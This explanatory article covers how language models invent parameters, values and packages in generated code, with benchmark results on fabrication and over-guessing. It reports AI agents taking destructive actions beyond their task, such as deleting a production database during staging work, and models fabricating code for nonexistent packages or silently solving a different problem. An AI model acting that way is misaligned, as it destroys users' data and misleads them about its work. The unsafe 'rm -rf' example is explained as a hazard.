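# Hallucinated parameters and unsafe commands in AI-generated code: how models fill the gaps in loose specifications

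## What a loose specification leaves open in generated code

A large language model (LLM) writes code the same way it writes prose. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, adds one, and repeats. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training in three stages: pre-training on large amounts of unlabelled text, fine-tuning on labelled examples of instructions and responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards output that people prefer. None of these stages gives the model a list of the functions that exist on a particular computer. Unless the prompt includes the documentation or the model can look it up, the names and values in its code come from patterns in the training text.

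Requests for code usually leave things out. A request is underspecified when several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it, and a specification is tighter the fewer such programs it permits. A model can ask about a gap, as a human programmer can, but it often fills the gap without asking. The result may be a sensible choice, a call that crashes, or a command that destroys the wrong data.

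### Functions, schemas, tool calls and agents

Suppose a company runs one copy of its system for customers, called production, and another where engineers test changes, called staging. It keeps backups of both, and its engineers have written a function, `delete_backup(env, id)`, that deletes one backup. The function's name and inputs make up its signature. The inputs, `env` and `id`, are called parameters, and the values a call gives them are called arguments, such as "staging" and "bk-0412" in `delete_backup(env="staging", id="bk-0412")`. Programmers often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters here because a model can invent a parameter the function doesn't have or make up the value of a real one, and the consequences differ.

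A schema describes permitted input or output in a form that software can check. It specifies field names, types, allowed values, and which fields a call must include. A schema for `delete_backup` might require two text fields and allow only "staging" and "production" in `env`.

Schemas matter most in tool calls, where a model requests an action instead of writing a program. *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the exchange. The developer sends the user's message and, for each tool, a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The model returns a structured block that names a tool and gives the arguments. If the tool is the developer's own, the developer's application runs the function and sends back the result, and the model continues.

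A coding agent works in a loop, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or an API call (a request to another program through its published interface), the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is over. Some users approve each action by hand, while others let the agent run freely, so no one sees a command before it takes effect.

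### Where the gaps come from

Now a user types "remove the old staging backups" to an agent that has `delete_backup`.

The most obvious gaps are in the task description. It gives no date for "old", and "remove" might mean delete or move to cheaper storage. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated, and they give "the old one" and "the stale config" as typical phrases that match several candidates. The request also has an ambiguous execution path, since several sequences of commands could carry it out with different effects. The agent could call `delete_backup` two hundred times, delete the files directly, or shorten the retention period so that the backups expire. Shortening the retention period would also delete more backups next month.

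A model may also have too little information about the interface. It might be given only the name `delete_backup` in a comment, or the signature, or the signature with a description of each parameter. If it has only the name, it has to fill in the whole parameter list itself. Even the signature doesn't show whether the company writes "production" or "prod", or where ids come from. Gao and colleagues observe that hallucination is more likely with private codebases and proprietary APIs, because the training data contained little or none of them. A company's own backup function falls into this category. Public libraries cause similar trouble when versions differ. One of their examples is a call to `torch.compile()` on a machine whose copy of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, predates version 2.0.

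The output format can also make a model invent a value. If the schema marks `id` as required and permits only text, every valid call contains an id, whether or not anyone supplied one. An escape value, such as null or "insufficient_evidence", would let the model report the gap, but only if the schema includes one. *PhantomFill* (2026) put the same question about the same input to thirteen models and changed only the form of the answer. The inputs held no answer, such as a post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. With a required field for sentiment, a model invented an answer in 40 trials out of 40. As *Padding to k* (2026) points out, every filled field in that design is necessarily an invention, so the figure does not carry over to forms that usually have an answer. *Padding to k* reports that a minimum count in a schema makes open-weight models (those anyone can download and run)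 pad their lists. A cleanup form that requires at least one backup to delete would put a model in the same position when no backup is old.

Tightening one part of a specification leaves the other gaps open or makes them worse. A complete function signature doesn't set a cutoff date for "old". Software can enforce a strict schema by blocking every token that would break it. This prevents the model from inventing a parameter, but if the schema requires an id and the model doesn't have one, it must make one up.

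### Four fills for the backup request

| Fill | What the agent writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated parameter | `delete_backup(env="staging", id="bk-0412", older_than="30d")` | Python stops with an error, since no parameter has that name |
| Fabricated value | `delete_backup(env="staging", id="2026-01-15")` | An error if no backup has that id; otherwise a backup that nobody chose disappears |
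| Wrong target | `delete_backup(env="production", id="bk-0388")` | The call runs normally and deletes a production backup |
| Unsafe default | `os.system("rm -rf /backups/staging/" + name)` | The script works for ordinary names; an empty name deletes the whole folder |

Human programmers also make some mistakes that crash a program and others that let it run but produce the wrong result. In an OpenStax textbook example, a division function raises an error when the call leaves out an argument, but prints 0.5 instead of 2.0 when the two arguments are swapped.

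Of the four fills, the hallucinated parameter is the one that normally causes a visible error. *DELULU*, a benchmark of code completions by Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), gives a typical pair. The correct line is `column('service', sa.String)`. The faulty one adds `nullable=False`, and Python stops because `column()` "got an unexpected keyword argument". SQLAlchemy, the database library in the example, also has a capitalized `Column` that does take `nullable`, which is probably why the line looks right. Erfanian and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet to write the faulty versions, so the pair shows how such an error behaves but not how often models make it. (Code that uses non-existent library features made up 8.1 to 40% of responses in tests by Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, mostly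 with older or small models.) The crash also depends on the function rejecting arguments it doesn't recognize. Some Python functions accept any keyword argument and ignore those they don't use. If `delete_backup` worked that way, the call in the table would delete bk-0412 whatever its age.

A fabricated value is one that the model puts into a real parameter although neither the user, the context nor an earlier tool result supplied it. In a mild case documented by Anthropic, a user asks "What's the weather?" and the tool requires a location, so Claude may call it with "New York, NY" and "fahrenheit", neither of which the user mentioned. The user then gets an accurate report about the wrong city. Anthropic adds that its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to detect the missing value and request it. A made-up backup ID will often match nothing and produce an error, but IDs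 that follow a pattern are easy to match by accident, and many companies name backups by date.

With a wrong target, the agent acts on an object other than the intended one, but every value in the call is real. "production" is a legal value and bk-0388 is an existing backup. Ji and colleagues cite a similar incident from 2026, in which an agent at a company called PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its volume-level backups while working on a staging task, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the system. They distinguish a wrong target from overscope, though one command can involve both. In overscope, an agent acts more broadly or destructively than the task needs, for example by deleting every staging backup when the user meant last year's.

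The deletion script has a different problem. With two hundred backups to remove, an agent may well write a short program instead of making two hundred calls. `os.system` passes text to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script adds each backup's name to the path without checking it. This works for bk-0412, but a semicolon ends one shell command and begins another, so anyone who can name a backup can make the script run a command of their own. Every function in the script exists, and the folder is the right one. But the user didn't say how carefully to handle the names, and the model wrote code that passes them to the shell unchecked. An unsafe default is a choice like this about a safety question the request left open. It works in ordinary use but fails dangerously outside it.

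### What counts as a hallucination

Research on generated code borrowed the term "hallucination" from research on ordinary text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual division in that earlier field between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, and extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot verify from the source or from outside knowledge. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) adapts a related scheme to programs and sorts hallucinations by whether the code conflicts with the task requirements, the surrounding context or facts about the world.

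For code, Miranda-Pena and colleagues take the facts in question to be existing libraries, APIs and the context that the user provides. They describe hallucinations as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed", which also serves as a test. A call that uses `older_than` would work if `older_than` existed, so it is a hallucination. A missing bracket is a syntax error because it breaks the language's grammar, and no imagined library would fix it. A script that compares two dates the wrong way round and deletes the newest backups has a logic error, even though every name in it is real. The test works less well when the code targets the wrong environment. If the user wrote "staging" and the code uses "production", the call conflicts with the supplied context, but there is no missing function to imagine. "Wrong target" is a more useful name for this error because it still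 applies when the user forgot to mention an environment.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. Gao and colleagues count a bubble sort as a hallucination if the user asked for a merge sort, and in one passage they include syntax mistakes. Erfanian and colleagues count only inventions that raise one of four specified runtime errors, because judging a silent failure takes a project's own tests or a human rater. They therefore call their benchmark a lower bound. Error rates under these definitions are not comparable, and any count that relies on crashes will miss the deleted production backup.

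Some unstated values are legitimate. If the engineers had declared `env="staging"` in the signature, a call without `env` would use a default that a person chose and wrote where others can read it. A reasonable inference also has a traceable source. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and Claude sends "San Francisco, CA". The user never named the state, but the parameter description specifies city and state, and few people would mean another San Francisco. Likewise, an agent that lists the staging backups and then passes on ids from that list has not invented any ids, though it still has to decide what "old" means.

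A timeout is harder to classify. A model asked for a function that fetches the list of backups from a web service may write `requests.get(url, timeout=30)`, which gives up if the service sends nothing for thirty seconds. Python's requests library does have a `timeout` parameter, but the user didn't specify thirty seconds, so the number is a fabricated value if the definition is read literally. Gao and colleagues, whose definition includes "context-unsupported elements", could count it as a hallucination. Under Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition it is not one, because it doesn't contradict a library, an API or anything the user supplied.

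The narrower reading seems right here. A backup id refers to a backup that either exists or doesn't, while the thirty-second limit refers to nothing and only sets how the program will behave. A human programmer would also have had to pick a number or leave the limit out, and without a limit requests can wait indefinitely. Gao and colleagues grant that flexible reasoning needs some generalisation. A model that could write only values somebody had stated would struggle to finish a ten-line program.

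But if the prompt includes a settings file that fixes every timeout at ten seconds, a value of 30 contradicts that file and is a hallucination even on the strict definition. If the thirty-second limit also applies to the delete request, and the service takes two minutes to delete a large backup, the program will report a failure while the deletion continues. A script that responds to failure by moving on to the next-oldest backup would then delete one more backup than the user wanted.

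## Why a language model fills a gap instead of reporting it

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function `fetch_backups(timeout)` that fetches the list of backups and gives up after the timeout. Python's requests library takes timeouts in seconds, but the programmer hasn't said whether callers will pass seconds or milliseconds. The model can pass the number to requests unchanged or divide it by a thousand first. If the company's other code passes 5000 to mean five seconds, a function that treats the number as seconds may wait 83 minutes for a server that isn't responding. If the other code passes 5, a function that treats it as milliseconds gives up almost immediately, and nearly every request fails.

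### One program from several readings

A model assigns a probability to every possible output y, given a request x. To see what an open question does to those probabilities, we can split them by what the programmer might have meant:

P(y|x) = Σ P(s|x) · P(y|x,s)

The sum runs over the possible intentions s. P(s|x) is the probability of an intention given the request x, and P(y|x,s) is the probability of the output y given that request and intention. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it doesn't imply that the model stores a list of intentions.

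Suppose the weights are 0.7 for seconds and 0.3 for milliseconds, and that under either reading the model has a 2% chance of outputting a question about the unit instead of code. If each reading leads to only one program, the seconds program has a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686, the milliseconds program 0.294, and the question 0.02. A system that always picks the most likely output returns the seconds program. It would return the same program if the weight on seconds were 0.999, so nobody can tell from the code how close the choice was.

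The most likely output can even belong to the less likely reading. If the model has three equally probable ways of writing the seconds program, each has a probability of about 0.23, so the milliseconds program, at 0.294, is the most likely output.

Because a model writes token by token, it chooses the unit at a particular point, perhaps where the code either divides by a thousand or doesn't, and all the later code builds on that choice. The model may also add a comment that gives the unit as seconds, which is useful but reads as though the programmer had asked for seconds.

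If most Python functions with a `timeout` parameter in the training text take seconds, the model will assign a high probability to seconds, even at a company that always uses milliseconds, unless something in the prompt indicates milliseconds.

Later tests and reviews can miss the choice a model makes when it fills a gap. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 small tasks that each leave one decision open, with two reference programs per task that differ only in that decision. Three models then wrote 600 test suites from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished the two programs. When a model reviewed the finished work for departures from the programmer's intent, only 4 of 30 reviews named the open decision. When a model reviewed the requirement itself, all 30 reviews named it, in lists with a median of seven points. These reviews covered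 only ten tasks, but they suggest that a model can often find a gap that it would otherwise fill without comment. The programmer then has to sort through the other points on the list.

### When repeated samples agree

Another way to find hidden choices is to ask for the same program several times. Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unsettled choice should vary between samples. If the two options have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and we ignore the chance that the model asks a question, five samples will all agree with probability 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%, so a check for disagreement would catch this gap about 83% of the time.

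If the model gives the two readings weights of 0.98 and 0.02, all five samples agree about 90% of the time, so the check usually misses the gap. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer reading at least once would require 149 samples. Yet the programmer may be just as likely to want milliseconds as before. Disagreement between samples measures the model's uncertainty, which can be small even when the request doesn't settle the choice.

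Some tools depend on such disagreement. ClarifyGPT, for example, runs several generated programs on the same inputs and asks the user a question only if their outputs differ. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the assumption behind these tools with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used three sets of Python problems: 378 beginners' exercises from MBPP+, 164 short functions from HumanEval+, and 182 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They also used versions of each set that other researchers had deliberately made underspecified. For MBPP+, these included ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions.

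For each problem, they sampled up to ten programs and ran them on the inputs from the benchmark's own tests. They stopped and recorded a disagreement as soon as two programs gave different outputs. If all ten gave the same outputs, they recorded a "semantic collapse", which they called detrimental if those outputs failed the benchmark's tests. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The models' programs kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the correct answer under the tests was the largest integer.

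| Benchmark | Detrimental collapse, original descriptions | Change with underspecified descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | from just over 3% of tasks | 1.07 to 3.67 times the original rate |
| MBPP+ | 10 to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 18 to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times |

The ranges cover the three models and, for MBPP+, the three kinds of rewriting. The more than fivefold rise in the paper's abstract is the top of the MBPP+ range. On LiveCodeBench the rate didn't rise. Competition problems are hard, and a model may fail one the same way ten times because it can't solve it, so the high rates there are weak evidence about gaps in the descriptions. The MBPP+ results are stronger evidence because the exercises are easy, and detrimental collapse still occurred on 23% to 55% of the underspecified ones.

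"Wrong" here means that the programs failed the original tests. If someone deletes a requirement from a description, the model may be unable to recover it, and its program may be a reasonable reading of what is left. Ten samples gave no sign of the missing requirement, so a disagreement check would not have detected it.

Disagreement was 2.79 times as common on average when the descriptions were underspecified, so a check of this kind catches some gaps. But on the underspecified MBPP+ tasks, all ten programs still behaved alike in 50 to 73% of cases.

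Ten samples are also too few to show that a model has only one reading. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, if ten programs agree, we can be 95% confident only that the next one has less than about a 26% chance of behaving differently. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 samples per task. They estimate that this would cost over $391 for one run of the MBPP+ exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some collapses disappear with more sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP+ tasks, the detrimental rate fell from 11.1% with ten samples to 8.5% with 25.

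The rate also depends on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The rate was 15.1% at a temperature of 0.2 and 10.3% at 1.0. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If the choice between seconds and milliseconds comes down to one token, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1.0 become about 0.986 and 0.014 at 0.2.

Richter and Papadakis then let GPT-4.1-mini ask clarifying questions whenever its samples disagreed, with another model playing a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% on the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, the question was about a difference between the model's own samples. If two programs both use the wrong unit but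 treat an empty list differently, the question will be about empty lists, not the unit.

Comparing programs from different models may work better. Mitsui cites results from another benchmark, Orchid, in which two programs for an ambiguous task behaved differently on 28% of inputs when they came from the same model and on 57% when they came from different models. A second model won't help, though, if both have learned to assume that timeouts are in seconds.

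### Requests that nobody can satisfy

A model may guess the programmer's unspecified timeout correctly, but no guess can satisfy a request for a package that nobody has published, so such a request shows more clearly whether the model will report a problem. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests of this general kind and gave them to 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters (here, the numbers a model learns in training). Some requests name fictional packages or compiler flags, and others ask for an algorithm that breaks a known mathematical limit or for code that meets contradictory requirements. A smaller group contains related mistakes, such as misspelled package names, which the model may be right to correct before carrying on.

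The models wrote code with no basis in fact in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The other 15% were sound answers, such as code that used the correct spelling of a package. The models refused only one of 1,547 similar but solvable requests, so they weren't refusing by habit.

The models gave no warning in 66% of the fabrications. In another 19%, they said the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13%, they solved a different problem without saying so. One prompt asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a fictional JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real.

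Stronger models fabricated less often and hedged more when they did. CodeLlama 7B, from 2023, fabricated on 90% of the requests, while MiniMax-M3, from 2026, did so on 23%. Hedged answers made up 4% of fabrications by CodeLlama and another older model, CodeGemma 7B, compared with 29% for the three models that fabricated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to stop in response. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation across all 17 models could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the model that sorted the responses agreed with a human about the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. Unhedged fabrication also remained the most common type for every model.

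Larger models fabricated less often, especially when the request was theoretically impossible. On those requests, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for those with at least 80 billion parameters. On requests involving fictional packages, flags and similar items, it fell only from 88% to 61%. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to size, because the smaller models ran in a compressed form and the larger ones didn't. Each model answered each request only once, and all were open-weight, so the percentages may not hold for the closed models that many programmers use.

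### How scoring can reward a guess

A model that writes "this package may not exist" and then writes code for it has the relevant information but doesn't act on it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such behaviour by the way developers train and test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero.

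Automated tests of code work the same way. If a benchmark's tests use seconds, `fetch_backups` passes when the model guesses seconds. A reply that asks for the unit always fails because it gives the tests no code to run. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine, SWE-bench, checks whether a model's changes to real software pass unit tests.

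They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1−p) · t/(1−t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 70% sure the unit is seconds would lose 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it should ask.

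A later experiment shows that models do respond to such instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. It reduced errors but lowered the share of correct answers, so it would lower a model's score on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the prompt stated how much credit an abstention would earn, the models abstained more as the credit rose, and the safeguard improved their scores.

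This shows that accuracy scores can penalize a more careful system, but the claim that such scores are why commercial models guess is an inference about how companies choose and train their models.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, come closer to testing the cause because they changed the reward. They trained four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models were much less likely to give that reply to unanswerable problems, such as those with a necessary fact removed. Qwen2.5-7B declined just 1% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set.

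They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73% of the unanswerable test problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had declined none before, declined 75%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell by at most five percentage points on four of five test sets, and by up to ten on the fifth, which had only 40 problems. A mathematics problem with a missing fact resembles a programming request with a missing unit, so the same change in training might work for code. But Shi and colleagues didn't train their models to write code or to ask questions.

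### Thin data and deference to the user

Models may also invent things because they have seen too little relevant text. Kalai and colleagues make this argument mathematically for models that have only been pre-trained. For arbitrary facts with no pattern, such a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A rarely used API parameter is a similar kind of fact.

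However, the theorem is of little use for a choice between two units. Its lower bound subtracts a term equal to two divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For a birthday, with 364 wrong dates, the term is about 0.005. For a choice between seconds and milliseconds, there is only one wrong answer, so the term is 2 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem is most useful when there are many possible wrong answers, as with package names and backup ids.

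It also assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, but later training can change those probabilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, stresses that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, though some other researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. More data might help with facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that earlier lower bounds of this kind weaken as the training data grows, which leaves open whether enough data could eliminate hallucinations. But more data would still not show which unit this programmer had in mind.

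Sparse training data fits part of what Dasu and colleagues found. Textbooks discuss famous impossibility results, while hardly anyone writes down that a package doesn't exist, and larger models improved much more on the impossibility results. But sparse data doesn't explain the hedged fabrications, where the model had already stated the problem, or why an open decision could be identified in the reviews in Mitsui's experiment as soon as someone asked about the requirement. Training models for restraint may therefore help even without giving them more knowledge. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with 4 billion parameters can match leading models in how well their stated confidence tracks their accuracy.

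Models may also fill gaps because they defer to the user. Many learn partly from human ratings, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training can favour a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance. A programmer who asks how to use `dotenv-vault-lite` implies that it exists, and a deferential model would answer as if it did.

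The wording of requests seemed to matter in *Refusing the Impossible*. Models fabricated on 64% of requests phrased as examples for internal documentation, but on only 43% of those from someone learning a language and 44% of those phrased as a quick question. The gap of about 21 points is uncertain (95% interval: 8 to 34 points), and each request appeared in only one wording. Simple obedience doesn't explain the pattern well, because requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a technical lead fell in the middle, at 52% and 56%. The models also readily corrected users when a mistake was easy to see, catching 86% of misspelled package names.

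The request for `fetch_backups` contains no false claim, so deference to a premise can't explain why a model doesn't ask about the timeout's unit. A broader kind of deference might explain it, if raters prefer a finished program to a question. But those raters would be rewarding a guess, just as an automated test does, so both explanations predict that the model won't ask. To tell them apart, someone would have to train copies of one coding model, some on human ratings and others on test results, and compare how often each group asks whether the timeout is in seconds.

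## Invented arguments, endpoints and packages in calls to real libraries and services

The unit of the timeout in `fetch_backups` depended on what one programmer meant, so it could not be looked up in a manual. The correct way to call a public library or web service is documented, and it is the same for everyone who uses the same version. Examples include the arguments that SQLAlchemy's `column()` accepts and the address for creating a new Google calendar. A model without that documentation still has to fill in these details when it writes the call.

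### How a model rebuilds an interface it cannot see

In one DELULU example, the faulty call adds `nullable=False` to `column()`. After `column('service', sa.String`, a closing bracket would finish the call correctly, while a comma would lead to another argument. In the training text, calls to the capitalized `Column` often continue with `nullable=False`. The two calls look almost identical up to that point, so the model also gives this continuation a high probability in `column()`.

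Other pairs in the DELULU benchmark also rely on resemblance. One faulty line reads `from Pillow import Image`. Programmers install this image library as Pillow but import it as `PIL`, whereas many Python packages use the same name for both. Another faulty line replaces `route` with `endpoint` and keeps the argument `defaults`. The resulting error message is about `defaults`, so an `endpoint` function does exist there but takes different arguments.

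Claude Sonnet wrote these errors on instruction, but Erfanian and colleagues also had 11 open-weight models complete the same code normally. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote code that ran without errors in 84.5% of 950 cases. It did better on parameters (90.6%) than on imports (77.1%). Nearby code often gives clues to a parameter's name, but a model mostly has to remember a package's name. Only 0.7 to 2.0% of the models' completions were closer to the planted error than to the correct line. These figures don't measure how often the models invent names, because a model can also make errors that Claude Sonnet didn't write.

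Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Inspector* that models updating Android code borrow from similar interfaces without being told to. They gave two open-weight models 51 snippets that used outdated functions and named the replacement for each function, but left the models to work out the code around it. In one snippet, the old function took a simple constant for the type of audio, while the new one takes an object that the program must build first. The model called the right function, but it built the object with `setStreamType`, a method from an older class, and `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that doesn't exist. Qwen2.5-32B invented at least one name in 26 of the 51 snippets, and Codestral did so in 21.

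Some parameters labelled as invented used to exist. Miranda-Pena and colleagues classify `use_line_collection` as imaginary in a call to `plt.stem`, a function in the plotting library Matplotlib. Earlier versions of Matplotlib accepted that parameter and later ones dropped it, so a model could have learned it from code that once worked.

If models rebuild interfaces from memory, they should do worse on rare ones. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* using CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one function from AWS or Azure, two cloud services. They counted how often each function's name appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. A call was valid if it fitted the function's signature, with no unknown arguments and no required ones missing. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote valid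 calls for 93.66% of tasks when the function appeared more than 100 times, 78.67% when it appeared 11 to 100 times, and 38.58% when it appeared ten times or fewer. Of its invalid calls to the rarest functions, 53% named a function that doesn't exist, 34% named the right function but gave it the wrong arguments, and 13% used a different real function.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, so the counts are only a proxy for what that data contains. But all 12 models in the study showed the same decline. For the smallest, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, the share of valid calls fell from 79% to 5%.

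An invented name can also affect the code after it. Jain and colleagues replaced a function's name with a plausible fake (such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`) in each of 171 real programs and had models continue from there. The continuations resembled the original code less than those written after the real name, but only by two to four percentage points.

Besides inventing parts of calls, models get them wrong in other ways, such as leaving out arguments. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 Python and 3,000 Java calls from GitHub, hid either the function's name or its arguments, and had GitHub Copilot and the open model StarCoder-7B fill in the missing part. They then sorted by hand a sample of the answers that didn't match the original code. Among the mismatched arguments, 25 to 43% were hallucinations, 15 to 29%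 left something out, and 20 to 35% were acceptable alternatives. In Python, Copilot omitted arguments slightly more often than it invented them. The percentages cover only the mismatches and would be much lower as shares of all calls.

Their category of hallucinated arguments also includes made-up values. In one Java example, the model passed `navigation_main_menu_titles` when the project's own list was called `navigation_main_titles`. The parameter was real, but the model got the list's name wrong, and the correct one would not have appeared in any public documentation.

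### What WAPIIBench measured

A call to a web service has more parts than a call to a local function. The program sends a request with an HTTP method (such as GET to read or POST to create), a URL, and arguments that may go in the URL, headers or body. The method and URL together make up the endpoint. Python usually raises an error if a program passes an unknown argument to a function. But the machine that sends a web request treats it as just text, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the server replies.

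*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAPIIBench to measure such mistakes. It has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four services: 174 for Slack, 167 for the project-management tool Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks and the correct requests with the services' full specifications in its prompt. Automated checks found nine faulty tasks, and the researchers found problems in 58 when they read all 395. They corrected these and made sure each task had only one right answer, so the benchmark tests knowledge of the interface rather than the ability to interpret a vague request.

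One task is to create a secondary calendar called "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. The correct program sends a POST request to `https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/calendars` with the arguments `summary` and `timeZone`. The calendar's name goes in `summary`, which is hard to guess for anyone used to services that call this field `name` or `title`.

The models received the name of the service and the task, but no documentation. They wrote JavaScript that used Axios, a common library for web requests. Running this code normally could have changed or deleted real data, so Maninger and colleagues intercepted each request before it left the machine and recorded its contents. They compared every part of it with the correct request and with the service's specification. This let them distinguish illegal URLs, which the service doesn't define, from real URLs that were wrong for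 the task.

The tests covered 21 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with two kinds of starter code. For "full completion", the code stopped just after `axios.`, and the model had to supply the method, URL and arguments. For "argument completion", the starter code already included the correct method and URL.

| | Full completion | Argument completion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct, GPT-4o | 60% | 77% |
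| Entirely correct, best open model (Code Llama 70B) | 30% | 40% |
| Illegal URLs, open models | 14 to 39% | URL supplied |
| Illegal URLs, GPT-4o | 9% | URL supplied |
| Illegal arguments, open models | not measured | 6 to 31% |
| Illegal arguments, GPT-4o | not measured | 5% |

The percentages for illegal URLs and arguments cover only code that ran. Several open models wrote almost no runnable code in full completion, so the range of 14 to 39% leaves them out.

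An illegal URL is a fairly harmless mistake, since the server will normally return a "not found" error. GPT-4o gave the correct URL 78% of the time and an illegal one 9% of the time. In the remaining 13% of cases, it gave a real URL that was wrong for the task, and such a request may succeed. Google Calendar, for example, has one endpoint that removes a calendar from a user's list and another that deletes the calendar itself. A program that calls the second instead of the first could destroy a shared calendar when the owner only wanted to hide it.

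Supplying the URL seems to have helped GPT-4o mainly by preventing URL errors. If nearly all its code ran, it got about 60/78, or 77%, of the requests entirely right when it produced the correct URL itself, the same share as when the URL was supplied for every task. StarCoder2-15B got 25% right with the URL supplied, slightly below its 26% in full completion. By the same calculation, it got about 43% right when it produced the correct URL itself. Probably the URLs it could produce belonged to endpoints whose arguments it could also produce, and supplying the other URLs didn't help it produce their arguments.

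The two kinds of starter code differ in more than how tightly they specify the task, because they also affected whether some models wrote a usable program at all. Qwen2.5-Coder mostly refused to continue after `axios.`, and Llama 3.1 skipped the method, so both scored about zero in full completion. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B then got 37% right in argument completion, but most of that rise is unrelated to knowing the endpoint. The starter code for argument completion also supplies the URL, which is part of what the model is scored on. Maninger and colleagues measured illegal arguments only in argument completion, so their results can't show whether a known endpoint makes a model invent fewer of them. A better test would keep the starter code the same and add only the list of permitted arguments to the prompt.

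The tasks are also simpler than much real work. They use few optional arguments and often contain placeholder values. The automated comparison can't check rules that some services state only in prose.

All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a programmer would see in 2026. A follow-up, *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), uses WAPIIBench to study retrieved documentation and constrained decoding, which blocks illegal arguments as the model writes. Evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. When Erfanian and colleagues showed models the two lines of each DELULU pair separately, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the correct line and rejected the faulty one in 92.1% of pairs, compared with 52.3% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models are much better at recognizing an invented name, but they have improved less at avoiding invented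 package names in their own code.

### Supplying the interface

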